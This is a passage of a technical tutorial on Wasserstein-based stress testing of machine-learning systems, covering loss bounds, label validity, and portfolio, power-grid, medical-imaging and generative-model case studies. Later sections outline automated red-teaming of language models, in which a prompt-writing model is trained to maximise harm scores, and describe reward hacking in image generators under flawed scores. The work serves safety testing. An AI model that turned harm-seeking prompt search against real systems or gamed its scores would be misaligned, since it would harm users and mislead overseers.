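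The tester can still measure part of the shift, the change in the mean. The squared distance between two samples equals the squared distance between their means plus the squared distance between the samples after centring. In this example, the difference between the means has a typical error of only 0.25. Changes of shape are harder to measure, so the tester should at least compare the result with the distance between two samples of ordinary days.

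Statistical theory offers another rule, which picks a ball large enough to contain the true distribution with probability 1 − β. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, gives the standard Wasserstein-1 radius for a large number *N* of observations in *m* dimensions:

$$\varepsilon_N=\left(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2N}\right)^{1/\max(m,2)}.$$

Halving this radius takes 2ᵐ times as much data when *m* is at least 2. That is 64 times as much for six funds and about four billion times for an image code of 32 numbers. The constants *c*₁ and *c*₂ also depend on the tails of the unknown distribution. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) points out that such radii can be far too conservative, while a radius chosen by rule of thumb has no coverage guarantee.

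Guo tried to improve on the formula by using a model to predict the radius from the data and a held-out set to correct the prediction. The resulting balls were more reliable in controlled experiments but were not consistently smaller and did not consistently lead to better decisions.

Even a perfect statistical radius covers only the gap between a sample and the distribution it came from, which shrinks to zero as data accumulate. A stress test is meant to cover changes in the distribution itself, such as a possible difference between last winter and next winter, and collecting more data doesn't make those changes smaller.

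If nobody can justify a single radius, the tester can sweep over many. *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* describes a sweep that moves the mean of one feature from its 5 per cent quantile to its 95 per cent quantile in 21 levels, while keeping the dataset as close as possible to the original in *W*₂. In census data, raising age made the classifiers predict more high earners, but only up to an age of about 50, a turning point that a test at a single level could have missed.

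### Plotting loss against displacement

For each γ in a sweep, the tester can plot the average loss of the samples against their measured mean squared displacement *d*². The curve starts at *d* = 0 with the ordinary loss, so readers see the nominal and stressed results together, as *Assured autonomy* recommends. The tester can also compare two systems at equal displacement, even if it took different values of γ to produce it.

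The curve also reveals some failures of the search. The highest possible loss is a concave function of the squared budget, so a measured point that lies below the straight line between two others is too low. The tester can raise it to the line without another search by applying the map from one of those two points to a random share of the inputs and the map from the other to the rest.

An average displacement can hide a few enormous moves, so a good report also gives its upper quantiles.

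### Lower and upper bounds

Let *R*(δ²) again stand for the highest expected loss within distance δ of *P*. Suppose a search has produced some map *T* with root mean square displacement *d*. The pairs (*x*, *T*(*x*)) form a coupling, so the generated distribution lies within *d* of *P*, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,\ell(\theta,T(x))\le R(d^2).$$

This lower bound needs no assumption about the loss or the search. A poor search gives a weaker bound, but still a true one.

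The upper bound comes from the penalised problem. A distribution within distance δ of *P* pays at most δ²/(2γ), so its expected loss exceeds the penalised maximum by no more than that:

$$R(\delta^2)\le\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\sup_u\Big\{\ell(\theta,u)-\frac{\|u-x\|^2}{2\gamma}\Big\}+\frac{\delta^2}{2\gamma}.$$

This is the certificate of Sinha and colleagues, and it holds for every γ and every δ. By strong duality, the best choice of γ makes it exact at any positive radius.

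Together, the two bounds can narrow down the worst-case loss considerably after a single run. For the loss ½*v*² and data from N(0, 1), a run at γ = 0.5 gives the map 2*x*, with a displacement of 1 and an average loss of 2. To bound the worst-case loss at δ = 0.5, the tester can apply the map to a random quarter of the data, which gives a lower bound of 0.875. The certificate gives an upper bound of 1.25, and the true value is 1.125.

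But the certificate contains a supremum, and gradient ascent gives only the value it reached. Let *e* be the average amount by which the reached values fall short of the true maxima. If the tester puts the reached values into the certificate at δ = *d*, the transport terms cancel and the formula gives the average loss of the samples, which is the lower bound again. The worst-case loss lies between that average and that average plus *e*.

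The error can be large. In the periodic example with θ = 0 and γ = 4, ascent never moves data that starts at 0. If all the data starts there, the supposed certificate is δ²/8, or 0.76 at δ = 2.47, but moving all the data to 2.47 produces a loss of 1.78.

When γ is below 1/ρ, each input's problem has a single peak, and the remaining gradient limits the shortfall:

$$e\le\frac{\mathrm{GN}_T^2}{2(1/\gamma-\rho)},$$

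where GN for *T* is the root mean square gradient of the particles on the full sample. Adding this amount turns the reached values into a valid upper bound. However, ρ has to bound the curvature of the loss everywhere. Sinha and colleagues suggest computing the curvature at each training point, which they describe as an approximate check. For a larger γ, the tester needs some other proof that each maximum is global, and for a deep network there is usually none.

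Both bounds so far apply to the distribution over which the loss is averaged. When that distribution is a finite sample, the lower bound extends easily to the population. If θ is fixed and the inputs were not used to train it or the map, the average loss is an ordinary sample mean. With 1,000 inputs and losses whose standard deviation is 2, its standard error is 0.06. Extending the certificate to the population requires an extra term that grows with the complexity of the model class. Sinha and colleagues warn that this term may be too large for security-critical use, and they omit it when they plot their certificate against the test loss. In those plots, for a synthetic problem and for handwritten digits, the certificate and the test loss are nearly equal at the radius reached in training.

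### When the right answer changes

In the image experiments of Cheng and colleagues, the map moved digits towards other classes while each digit kept its original label. If a 3 has become an 8, a classifier that answers 8 is correct, but the loss counts that answer as an error. An infinite penalty on changing the label doesn't prevent this, because it fixes only the label and the image can still change.

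The problem tends to get worse as the system improves. Sinha and colleagues weakened the distance penalty until each of several classifiers misread a picture of an 8. Their robustly trained classifier read its altered picture as a 3, and they count it in the classifier's favour that its mistakes look reasonable to the human eye. But some of those mistakes may be correct readings of a changed digit. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) cites an earlier human assessment by Riccio and Tonella, who found that inputs that fool a high-quality system are more likely to be invalid than inputs that fool a poor one. Raw error rates on such inputs can therefore understate the better system's advantage.

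Under FlowDRO's attack on CIFAR-10, the classifier got 76 per cent of images wrong. If human judges decided that half of the misclassified images no longer showed the original object, the demonstrated error rate would be 38 per cent.

In some problems, the tester can calculate the correct result for shifted data. A seller's cost follows directly from the demand, and a conventional solver can find the right answer for each shifted input in a power-grid problem. *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* uses census records, for which there is no solver. It states that it cannot compute accuracy on shifted data because the true labels are unknown, so it measures how the predictions change.

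For images, people can supply new labels. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) used 364 assessors and 182 surveys, and two people judged each generated image that a classifier had misclassified. For the digit and CIFAR-10 images, they chose one of the ten classes or marked the image as invalid, and the study counted how often both agreed on its validity. The study rejected automatic validators because these only check whether an image resembles the training data, so they would accept a clean 8 made from a 3.

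Testing the samples on a second model is an easier check. If only the model a sample was made for misclassifies it, the adversary has probably found a quirk of that model. If several independently trained models all give answers that differ from the label, they may share a weakness, or the label may be wrong. Comparing their answers helps to distinguish these two cases. When they all classify the former 3 as an 8, a human should judge the sample before anyone counts it as a failure.

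### Plausibility and search quality

The transport penalty depends on how far an input moves and not on the probability density at its destination, so a short move can still end at a very unlikely value. In the first section's example, the map 1.5*x* takes an input from 3 to 4.5, where the standard normal density is about 280 times lower.

Adaptive stress testing, a method for testing autonomous systems in simulation, searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure such as a collision (*Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, 2019). A tester with a transport map can apply this idea by fitting a density model to ordinary data and using it to rank the generated failures from most to least likely. The ranking will be least reliable for the rarest samples, because the density model had little data like them.

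The same trade-off arises in driving research. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) observes that pure adversarial optimisation can produce unrealistic behaviour, while strict realism can make the adversary ineffective. *SaFeR* (2026) restricts its adversarial vehicle to moves that an ordinary traffic model considers likely. In the first phase of its evaluation, the vehicle under attack replays a recorded route and cannot react. A high collision rate in this phase shows that the generator can create conflicts, but a driver who could brake might avoid many of the collisions.

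*Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) pairs the collision rate with the rate at which the adversarial vehicle leaves the road, and treats a high off-road rate as a sign of poor realism. It also measures how widely the points of impact vary around the tested car. Without this measure, a generator could score well by repeating the same crash.

To test the search, the tester restarts the ascent several times from slightly different positions and keeps the highest penalised value for each input. Any improvement reduces the shortfall *e* by the same amount. If ten restarts all reach the same value, the tester has some reassurance but no upper bound, because all ten may have missed the same distant peak. If a neural network generates the samples, the tester should report its loss on held-out inputs alongside the loss that ascent reaches from those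 inputs.

### Judging by decisions: the portfolio study

In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues argue that realism and likelihood scores are secondary when the samples are used to make a decision. For stress tests, they recommend measuring tail losses, violated constraints and how sensitive the decision is, and comparing the generator with other adversaries. They consider decision regret the most informative measure in many cases. This regret is the extra loss from optimising for the constructed distribution instead of the one that occurs.

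For example, the seller from the first section ordered 117 units before mean demand rose to 120. The expected cost of that order is about 45 times the cost of one unsold unit. The best order for the new demand would cost 28 times as much as one unsold unit, so the regret is 17 times that unit cost. Nobody can compute the regret in advance, but it can be estimated from held-out periods.

The tutorial's portfolio study tries such a test on daily returns from 2023 to 2025, with the data through 2024 for training. The six funds hold large and small US companies, developed and emerging foreign markets, bonds and gold. The loss is a smoothed shortfall below a target *q* of 2 per cent per day:

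$$\ell=\frac1\beta\log\Big(1+e^{\beta(q-w^\top r)/s}\Big),\qquad\beta=4,$$

where *r* is the vector of returns and *s* is the average absolute daily return. Funds like these rarely gain 2 per cent in a day, so the loss is almost always close to the straight line (*q* − *w*ᵀ*r*)/*s*. If it were exactly linear, the adversary would move every scenario by −γ*w* in scaled units, and the designer would minimise

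$$\phi(w)=\frac{q-w^\top\mathbb{E}[r]}{s}+\frac{\gamma}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

Here robust training is close to maximising the average return minus a penalty for concentration. ‖*w*‖² measures concentration, and is 1 when everything is in one fund and 1/6 when all six funds have equal weights. The penalty grows with γ, so a small γ favours the fund with the best past average, and a large γ moves the portfolio towards equal weights.

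Cheng and colleagues compared a portfolio optimised without an adversary to four robust portfolios, with γ set to 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. The portfolio with γ = 0.1 had the highest cumulative wealth over the test period. Its adversary was mild, moving no scenario by more than a tenth of the funds' average absolute daily return.

Cheng and colleagues also ran a stressed version of the test, which subtracts 0.001 from every fund's daily return. Each portfolio's weights sum to one, so its daily return also falls by exactly 0.001. Over a year of about 250 trading days, this lowers every portfolio's final wealth by about 22 per cent and can hardly change their ranking. They describe this stress as intentionally simple. It cannot show whether robust training protects against a shift that lowers some funds' returns more than others'.

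The choice of γ is another weakness, because the comparison that favours 0.1 uses the test period. One year of returns may have suited that mix of funds by chance. A cleaner design would choose γ on the last months of 2024, then use 2025 once, to test the chosen value.

A loss–displacement curve for each frozen portfolio would give more information about robustness than the uniform shift does. With the linear loss, the worst-case loss at radius δ is the average loss plus δ‖*w*‖, so it rises with slope 1 for a portfolio in a single fund and 0.41 for equal weights. The curves therefore show how large a shift has to be before diversification outweighs a lower average return.

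### Results from power and medicine

*ML-OPF-Bench* (2026) tests neural networks that replace solvers for optimal power flow, the problem of meeting electricity demand at the lowest cost without overloading the grid. It shifts the loads on a standard 118-node grid and tests the trained models without retraining them. When the loads became more variable, the error and violation measures typically tripled in the simplified "DC" version of the problem and doubled in the full "AC" version. Performance worsened far more in a scenario with increased power, where one plain neural network's prediction error in the DC version rose from 0.711 to 78.020 per cent.

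Training losses that encoded the physical constraints didn't prevent the failure. Only two methods kept violations low, and both corrected the network's answers using the constraints of the new scenario. A tester would have to measure the displacement of both shifts on the same scale to learn whether the second is a worse kind of shift or only a larger one.

The AC results can also mislead, because the benchmark calculates error, violations and cost only for cases in which the power-flow calculation converges. One graph network had no converged cases in the increased-power scenario, so the benchmark gives no error figure for its most complete failure. Averages over the converged cases should therefore be reported with the convergence rate.

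Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, checked generated medical images against real shifts. Their generator redraws a patient's image as if it came from another scanner or from a patient of the other recorded sex. They compared the change in each classifier's performance on these images with the change on real images from the target group, and did the same for simple edits such as blurring and extra contrast. They matched the real groups on diagnosis, and for X-rays also on age, so that a different mix of patients would not distort the comparison.

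| Shift | Correlation with real change, generated images | Correlation, best simple edit | Generated images give the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Recorded sex, X-ray | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 83% |
| Both together, X-ray | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Mammography scanner | 0.69 | lower | 96% |

The correlation of 0.93 overstates how well the test ranks classifiers, because it pools nine classifiers that got worse on the new scanner with nine that improved. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between rankings, is reported as 0.49. It would be about 0.53 for a test that separated the two groups perfectly but ordered the classifiers within each at random. The generated images predict well which change of scanner hurts performance, but this result gives little reason to use them to choose the best classifier for a given scanner. For one mammography scanner,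 they also clearly underestimated the drop in performance.

Stammel and colleagues trained the generator on images from the target scanners, so it reproduced a known shift, whereas a worst-case search has to find an unknown one. Their comparison with real data can still be adapted to test such a search. If data from a new hospital lie at distance δ from the old data, the true worst-case loss at that distance is at least the loss on the new data, provided the adversary could make the same changes. If the real loss lies above the adversary's curve, the search has missed a shift that causes a higher loss. In high dimensions the check is lenient, because sampling noise inflates the measured distance, so the hospital's loss is compared with that of an adversary allowed too large a shift.

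## Stress-testing a generative model

The portfolio study tested a portfolio, with a generative model supplying ordinary return scenarios. Xie and Cheng describe the same setup for images, in which a pre-trained generator produces ordinary pictures and a worst-case map alters them until a classifier fails.

A tester may also want to find the failures of a generator itself. An image model might draw something unsafe or leave out half of what its prompt describes, and a language model might give dangerous advice. Cheng and colleagues tested their transport-map method on a regression model and image classifiers, and no published experiment appears to apply it to a generator of this kind. The evidence about how well it would work on one therefore comes from related methods.

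### Moving the noise

Most image generators turn random noise into a picture. Let *z* be the noise, drawn from N(0, *I*), let $G_\theta(z)$ be the output, and let *s* be a score that is high when the output is wrong or harmful. The loss is then ℓ(θ, *z*) = *s*($G_\theta(z)$), the reference distribution is the noise, and the adversary's map moves noise vectors:

$$\min_\theta\max_T\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim N(0,I)}\Big[s\big(G_\theta(T(z))\big)-\frac{1}{2\gamma}\|T(z)-z\|^2\Big].$$

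In a stress test the tester freezes θ, and only the maximisation remains. Training θ also requires the generator's ordinary training loss, because a generator could do very well on this objective alone by drawing the same harmless picture for every *z*. If the generator takes a prompt *c*, the objective also averages over prompts, and a map *T*(*z*, *c*) can move the noise differently for each prompt without changing the prompt.

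Noise is a convenient reference distribution. Its density is known exactly, so Brenier's theorem applies without approximation. A program can also draw any number of fresh noise vectors, so a network that learns the map doesn't have to reuse a fixed set of training samples.

### A noise map trained for the opposite purpose

The closest published design improves a generator's output instead of looking for failures. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Hypernetworks*, trained a network *f* that adjusts the noise before it enters a frozen image generator *G*. They minimised

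$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim N(0,I)}\Big[\tfrac12\|f(z)\|^2-r\big(G(z+f(z))\big)\Big],$$

where *r* is a reward for good pictures. With *T*(*z*) = *z* + *f*(*z*) and γ = 1, this is the adversary's objective with its sign reversed and *r* in place of *s*. As in FlowDRO, the network trains directly on the penalised objective.

Eyring and colleagues trained on about 70,000 prompts, using a reward that combined four existing models that score picture quality and how well a picture matches its prompt. They tested on new prompts from GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether a picture has the objects, number of objects, colours and positions the prompt asks for. The table gives the mean score and the time per picture.

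| Generator | Unchanged | Learned noise map | Best of many samples | Gradient search for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo | 0.49 (0.2 s) | 0.57 (0.3 s) | 0.60 (10 s) | 0.63 (20 s) |
| SANA-Sprint | 0.70 (0.2 s) | 0.75 (0.3 s) | 0.79 (15 s) | 0.81 (30 s) |
| FLUX-schnell | 0.68 (0.7 s) | 0.72 (0.9 s) | not reported | 0.76 (40 s) |

The learned map achieved about half the improvement of a separate search, in roughly 1 to 2 per cent of the time. If a worst-case map fell equally short, a tester who relied on it alone would seriously underestimate the generator's weakness. The comparison is indirect, because GenEval is not the reward the map was trained on, and bad pictures may be easier or harder to reach than good ones.

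Sampling many pictures and keeping the best one also did nearly as well as the gradient search. Anyone testing a generator can always do this, so an adversary is worth building only for failures that are too rare to find by sampling.

### What a displacement of the noise means

In most stress tests, the tester has to argue about whether a given distance is large. With Gaussian noise, a displacement also has a meaning in terms of probability. Suppose the adversary shifts all the noise by δ along the first axis. At a point *v*, the logarithm of the new density divided by the old one is δ*v*₁ − δ²/2. Under the new distribution *v*₁ averages δ, so the KL divergence of the shifted noise from the original is

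$$\delta\cdot\delta-\frac{\delta^2}{2}=\frac{\delta^2}{2}.$$

This is 0.5 for δ = 1 and 4.5 for δ = 3.

Any other distribution at the same *W*₂ distance has at least this much KL divergence. Eyring and colleagues derive a formula for noise moved by a smooth map *z* + *f*(*z*), in which *J* is the matrix of derivatives of *f*:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\|f(z)\|^2+\operatorname{tr}J(z)-\log\big|\det(I+J(z))\big|\Big].$$

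The best map is the gradient of a convex function, so the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of *I* + *J* are positive. The last two terms therefore add up to $\sum_i(\lambda_i-1-\log\lambda_i)$, which is never negative and is zero only if every eigenvalue is 1. The first term is half the squared *W*₂ distance. For example, doubling one-dimensional noise gives N(0, 4), which is at distance 1, so the first term is 0.5, but the KL divergence is 0.81.

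An upper limit on KL divergence would be more useful, because passing two noise distributions through the same generator cannot increase the divergence between them. Xie and Cheng point out that the divergence stays the same if the generator is invertible. A small displacement doesn't guarantee a small divergence, however, so the tester also has to account for the derivative terms.

Eyring and colleagues drop those terms from training. They prove that if *f* changes by at most *L* times the change in its input, with *L* < 1, then dropping the terms changes the divergence by at most *d*(−log(1 − *L*) − *L*), where *d* is the number of dimensions. Stable Diffusion v1.5, a widely used image generator, starts from 16,384 random numbers. For *d* = 16,384, the bound is about 88 when *L* = 0.1 and 0.8 when *L* = 0.01, so it is informative only for a very smooth map.

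A pure shift also gives a lower bound on the generator's failure rate in ordinary use. Suppose half of the outputs fail after a shift of δ. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, among all the sets of noise vectors that could cause these failures, the half-space beyond a plane through the new mean has the lowest probability under the original noise. That probability is the normal tail beyond δ, so the ordinary failure rate is at least that high.

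| Shift δ | KL divergence | Ordinary failure rate is at least | Expected wait for a failure at 0.2 s per picture is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 in 6 | 1.3 seconds |
| 2 | 2 | 1 in 44 | 9 seconds |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1 in 740 | 2.5 minutes |
| 5 | 12.5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 8 days |

For this kind of failure, plain sampling is good enough at δ = 3, but an adversary could save days at δ = 5. Other maps give a weaker bound on the ordinary failure rate. If the tester knows only that half of the outputs fail at a KL divergence of 4.5, it could be as low as about 1 in 32,000.

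Without a penalty, the search can leave the region where noise normally falls. With 16,384 coordinates, almost every noise vector has a length within 3 of 128, although the density is highest at zero. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (2024) reports a run in which, after 1,000 gradient steps, all the pictures were unlike anything the generator normally produces. It attributes this to noise vectors drifting into regions almost never sampled in training. The transport penalty discourages such drift. To shorten typical vectors from 128 to 120, the adversary has to move them by about 8, which implies a KL divergence of at least about 32.

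### Gradients through the sampler

With a diffusion model, the adversary's gradient has to pass back through every denoising step. In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) optimised the noise for each picture over 50 iterations of 100 sampling steps, a total of 5,000 denoising steps, not counting the backward passes. Doing the same for 1,000 particles would take five million. Their sampler adds fresh noise at every step, so they optimised the whole sequence of noise vectors, not just the first. The KL calculation still applies because the whole sequence is Gaussian.

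Eyring and colleagues avoided most of this computation by using generators distilled to work in one or a few steps. According to *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025), one-step generators are also easier to steer, because the starting noise indicates the final picture more clearly. However, a distilled generator is a different system from the original, so a tester has to check that the original fails in the same way.

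Zhai and colleagues show that tiny changes in the noise can produce very different pictures. The adversary's loss therefore has steep slopes and many peaks, so a γ small enough to guarantee a single peak would hardly move the noise. Comparing the pictures before and after the move is also less useful, since the picture from *T*(*z*) may have little in common with the picture from *z*.

Zhai and colleagues also prove that closeness in noise does not imply closeness between the resulting distributions of pictures. They compare the pictures from one starting vector with those from another. Their result is consistent with the bound of Eyring and colleagues, under which a generator cannot increase KL divergence, because that bound compares the whole population of pictures before and after the map. A tester can still use the population bound, but it doesn't limit how much any one picture changes.

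### When the score is wrong

The adversary may raise the score without finding real failures. Zhai and colleagues used an earlier method to optimise an image model's noise for an aesthetic score. When the prompt asked for a fly, the result scored highly but did not show one. When they rewarded darkness, the same method produced almost completely black pictures and left out the white cat in the prompt. In a stress test, a harm classifier that mistakes red paint for blood would lead the adversary to pictures of paint.

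Penalising KL divergence from the original generator does not solve this. *GARDO* (2025) shows that if two pictures are equally likely under the original generator, the best penalised distribution produces them in the ratio $e^{(s_1-s_2)/\lambda}$, where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are their scores and λ is the penalty weight. If λ is 1 and a harmless picture's score is 5 points too high, that picture becomes 148 times as frequent as an equally harmless one with a correct score.

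*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found the same problem in practice. Training with a KL penalty took longer to reach a given reward, but at that reward the pictures showed much the same shortcuts as without the penalty. The paper's remedy is to optimise several rewards together. Similarly, a tester could make the adversary raise the lowest of several harm scores, so that a picture counts as harmful only if every score is high. It would also help to keep one scorer out of the search and use it to check the results before people judge them.

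Zhai and colleagues instead added a penalty on how far the distribution of pictures drifts from the one the original noise would have produced. In a study, people preferred the resulting pictures to those of the earlier method in 80 per cent of comparisons. The same penalty could keep a stress test closer to ordinary outputs, but it would also exclude failures that look unusual.

### Varied noise, similar pictures

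A tester wants many different failures. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) proves that maximising a reward without a penalty leads to a single output, the one with the highest reward. The transport penalty keeps the moved noise vectors different from one another, but their pictures may still look alike. *It's Never Too Late* (Harrington, Koepke and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading text-to-image models produce surprisingly similar pictures from the same prompt with different noise. The tester should therefore measure variety in the pictures and use many prompts.

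Harrington and colleagues also found that optimising the noise for variety restores much of the lost variety. An adversary could add a variety term to its objective, but then the best destination for each noise vector would depend on all the others, and the problem would no longer split into a separate search for each vector.

Random sampling is another way to get variety. With a KL penalty in place of the transport penalty, the worst-case noise has a density proportional to $e^{-\|z\|^2/2}\,e^{s(G(z))/\lambda}$, and one can draw from it with Langevin dynamics, as in Sinkhorn DRO:

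$$z\;\leftarrow\;z+\eta\Big(\frac1\lambda\,\partial_z s(G(z))-z\Big)+\sqrt{2\eta}\;\xi,\qquad \xi\sim N(0,I).$$

In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues describe this sampler for a different problem, in which a generator's output must agree with a measurement and the measurement's log-likelihood replaces *s*/λ.

### Why text is harder

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using random numbers to choose each one. Suppose it picks "yes" when a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.6 and "no" otherwise. The answer changes only when the number crosses 0.6, so the gradient with respect to the number is zero everywhere else. Particle ascent on the random numbers would therefore leave them at their starting values.

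The prompt is the more natural thing to vary, but prompts are discrete, so a tester cannot change one continuously. However, a language model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, before processing it. A tester with access to the model's weights can change these embeddings continuously and apply the usual penalty. Most of the resulting points match no token, so no user could type them. Replacing each point with the nearest token gives a real prompt but may undo the increase in loss.

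The embedding search can still give a rough upper bound on the loss from real prompts. Its search space includes every real prompt within a given distance, so a perfect search would find a loss at least as high as that of the worst real prompt. In practice, the search may stop at a lower local maximum. The distance is also a questionable measure of similarity, since adding the word "not" is a small edit that can reverse a request.

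The usual substitute is a second language model that writes prompts. It starts as a model *P* of what ordinary users ask, and training then changes its distribution *Q* to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim Q}\,s(c)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P),$$

where *s*(*c*) is the average harm score of the tested model's answers to the prompt *c*. This is KL-penalised DRO over prompts. It requires only scores from the tested model, because the prompt writer can learn by reinforcement learning. The price of a topic depends on how rarely users raise it. If *Q* contains only prompts from a set that makes up a fraction *p* of ordinary use, the KL divergence is at least ln(1/*p*). For one prompt in a million this is 13.8, the same as for a noise shift of about 5.3.

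KL divergence doesn't account for meaning, so it penalises an unusual paraphrase of a common question as much as any other prompt that users write equally rarely. As in other uses of a KL penalty, the adversary also cannot reach outcomes that have zero probability under the reference model. In a five-state decision problem from *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026), where a catastrophe had zero probability under the ordinary model, the Wasserstein worst case was −345, about a hundred times worse than the KL one. A language model usually gives every prompt some probability, so the limit is less strict for text. But a prompt writer that learns from its own samples will rarely generate a prompt to which it assigns extremely low probability.

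### Robust training of diffusion and language models

Researchers have applied distributionally robust formulations to generators mainly to train them. In these studies, the adversary changes the data or intermediate inputs used in training, and the result is a new model rather than a collection of failures.

*Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (2025) addresses a mismatch between training and generation in diffusion models. During training, each denoising step receives real data with noise added, but during generation it receives the previous step's output, including any errors. The paper uses adversarial training to prepare the model for the worst input distribution in a KL ball at each step. The loss is the usual denoising error, so the method makes generation more reliable but does not search for harmful content. Wen and Yang, by contrast, use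 a diffusion model as the adversary against another system.

For language models, most of the work concerns human preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model π on pairs of answers to a prompt *c*, where people preferred *y*⁺ to *y*⁻. Its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+|c)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-|c)}\Big]\Big),$$

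where σ is the logistic function, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this training, and β is a positive constant. The loss is small when training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one.

Preferences differ between groups of users and change over time. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) therefore minimises this loss under the worst distribution of comparisons near the recorded one, with nearness measured by either Wasserstein distance or KL divergence. Ordinary DPO did worse when the reward used for evaluation differed from the one behind the training data, and both robust versions were less affected. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) applies a similar approach to training in which the model keeps generating new answers.

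The review *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cautions that the transport cost in the Wasserstein version may not match what people consider similar, and that the recorded preferences may be systematically wrong.

*TPO* (2026) gives the adversary three separate budgets: one for changing the proportions of different groups in the data, one for moving the prompts within each group and one for reversing the recorded preferences. If reversing a preference has a transport cost of 1, a radius of 0.1 for the third budget lets the adversary reverse up to 10 per cent of the preferences. A designer who trusts the labels but expects new topics can set a small budget for reversals and a larger one for prompts.

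*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) studies in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt, and requires good performance on every distribution of tasks in a Wasserstein ball. A stress test could use the same kind of input, keeping a finished model frozen while moving the numerical examples in its prompt. Unlike words, these numbers can change continuously, and for a task such as regression the tester can calculate the correct answer after each move.
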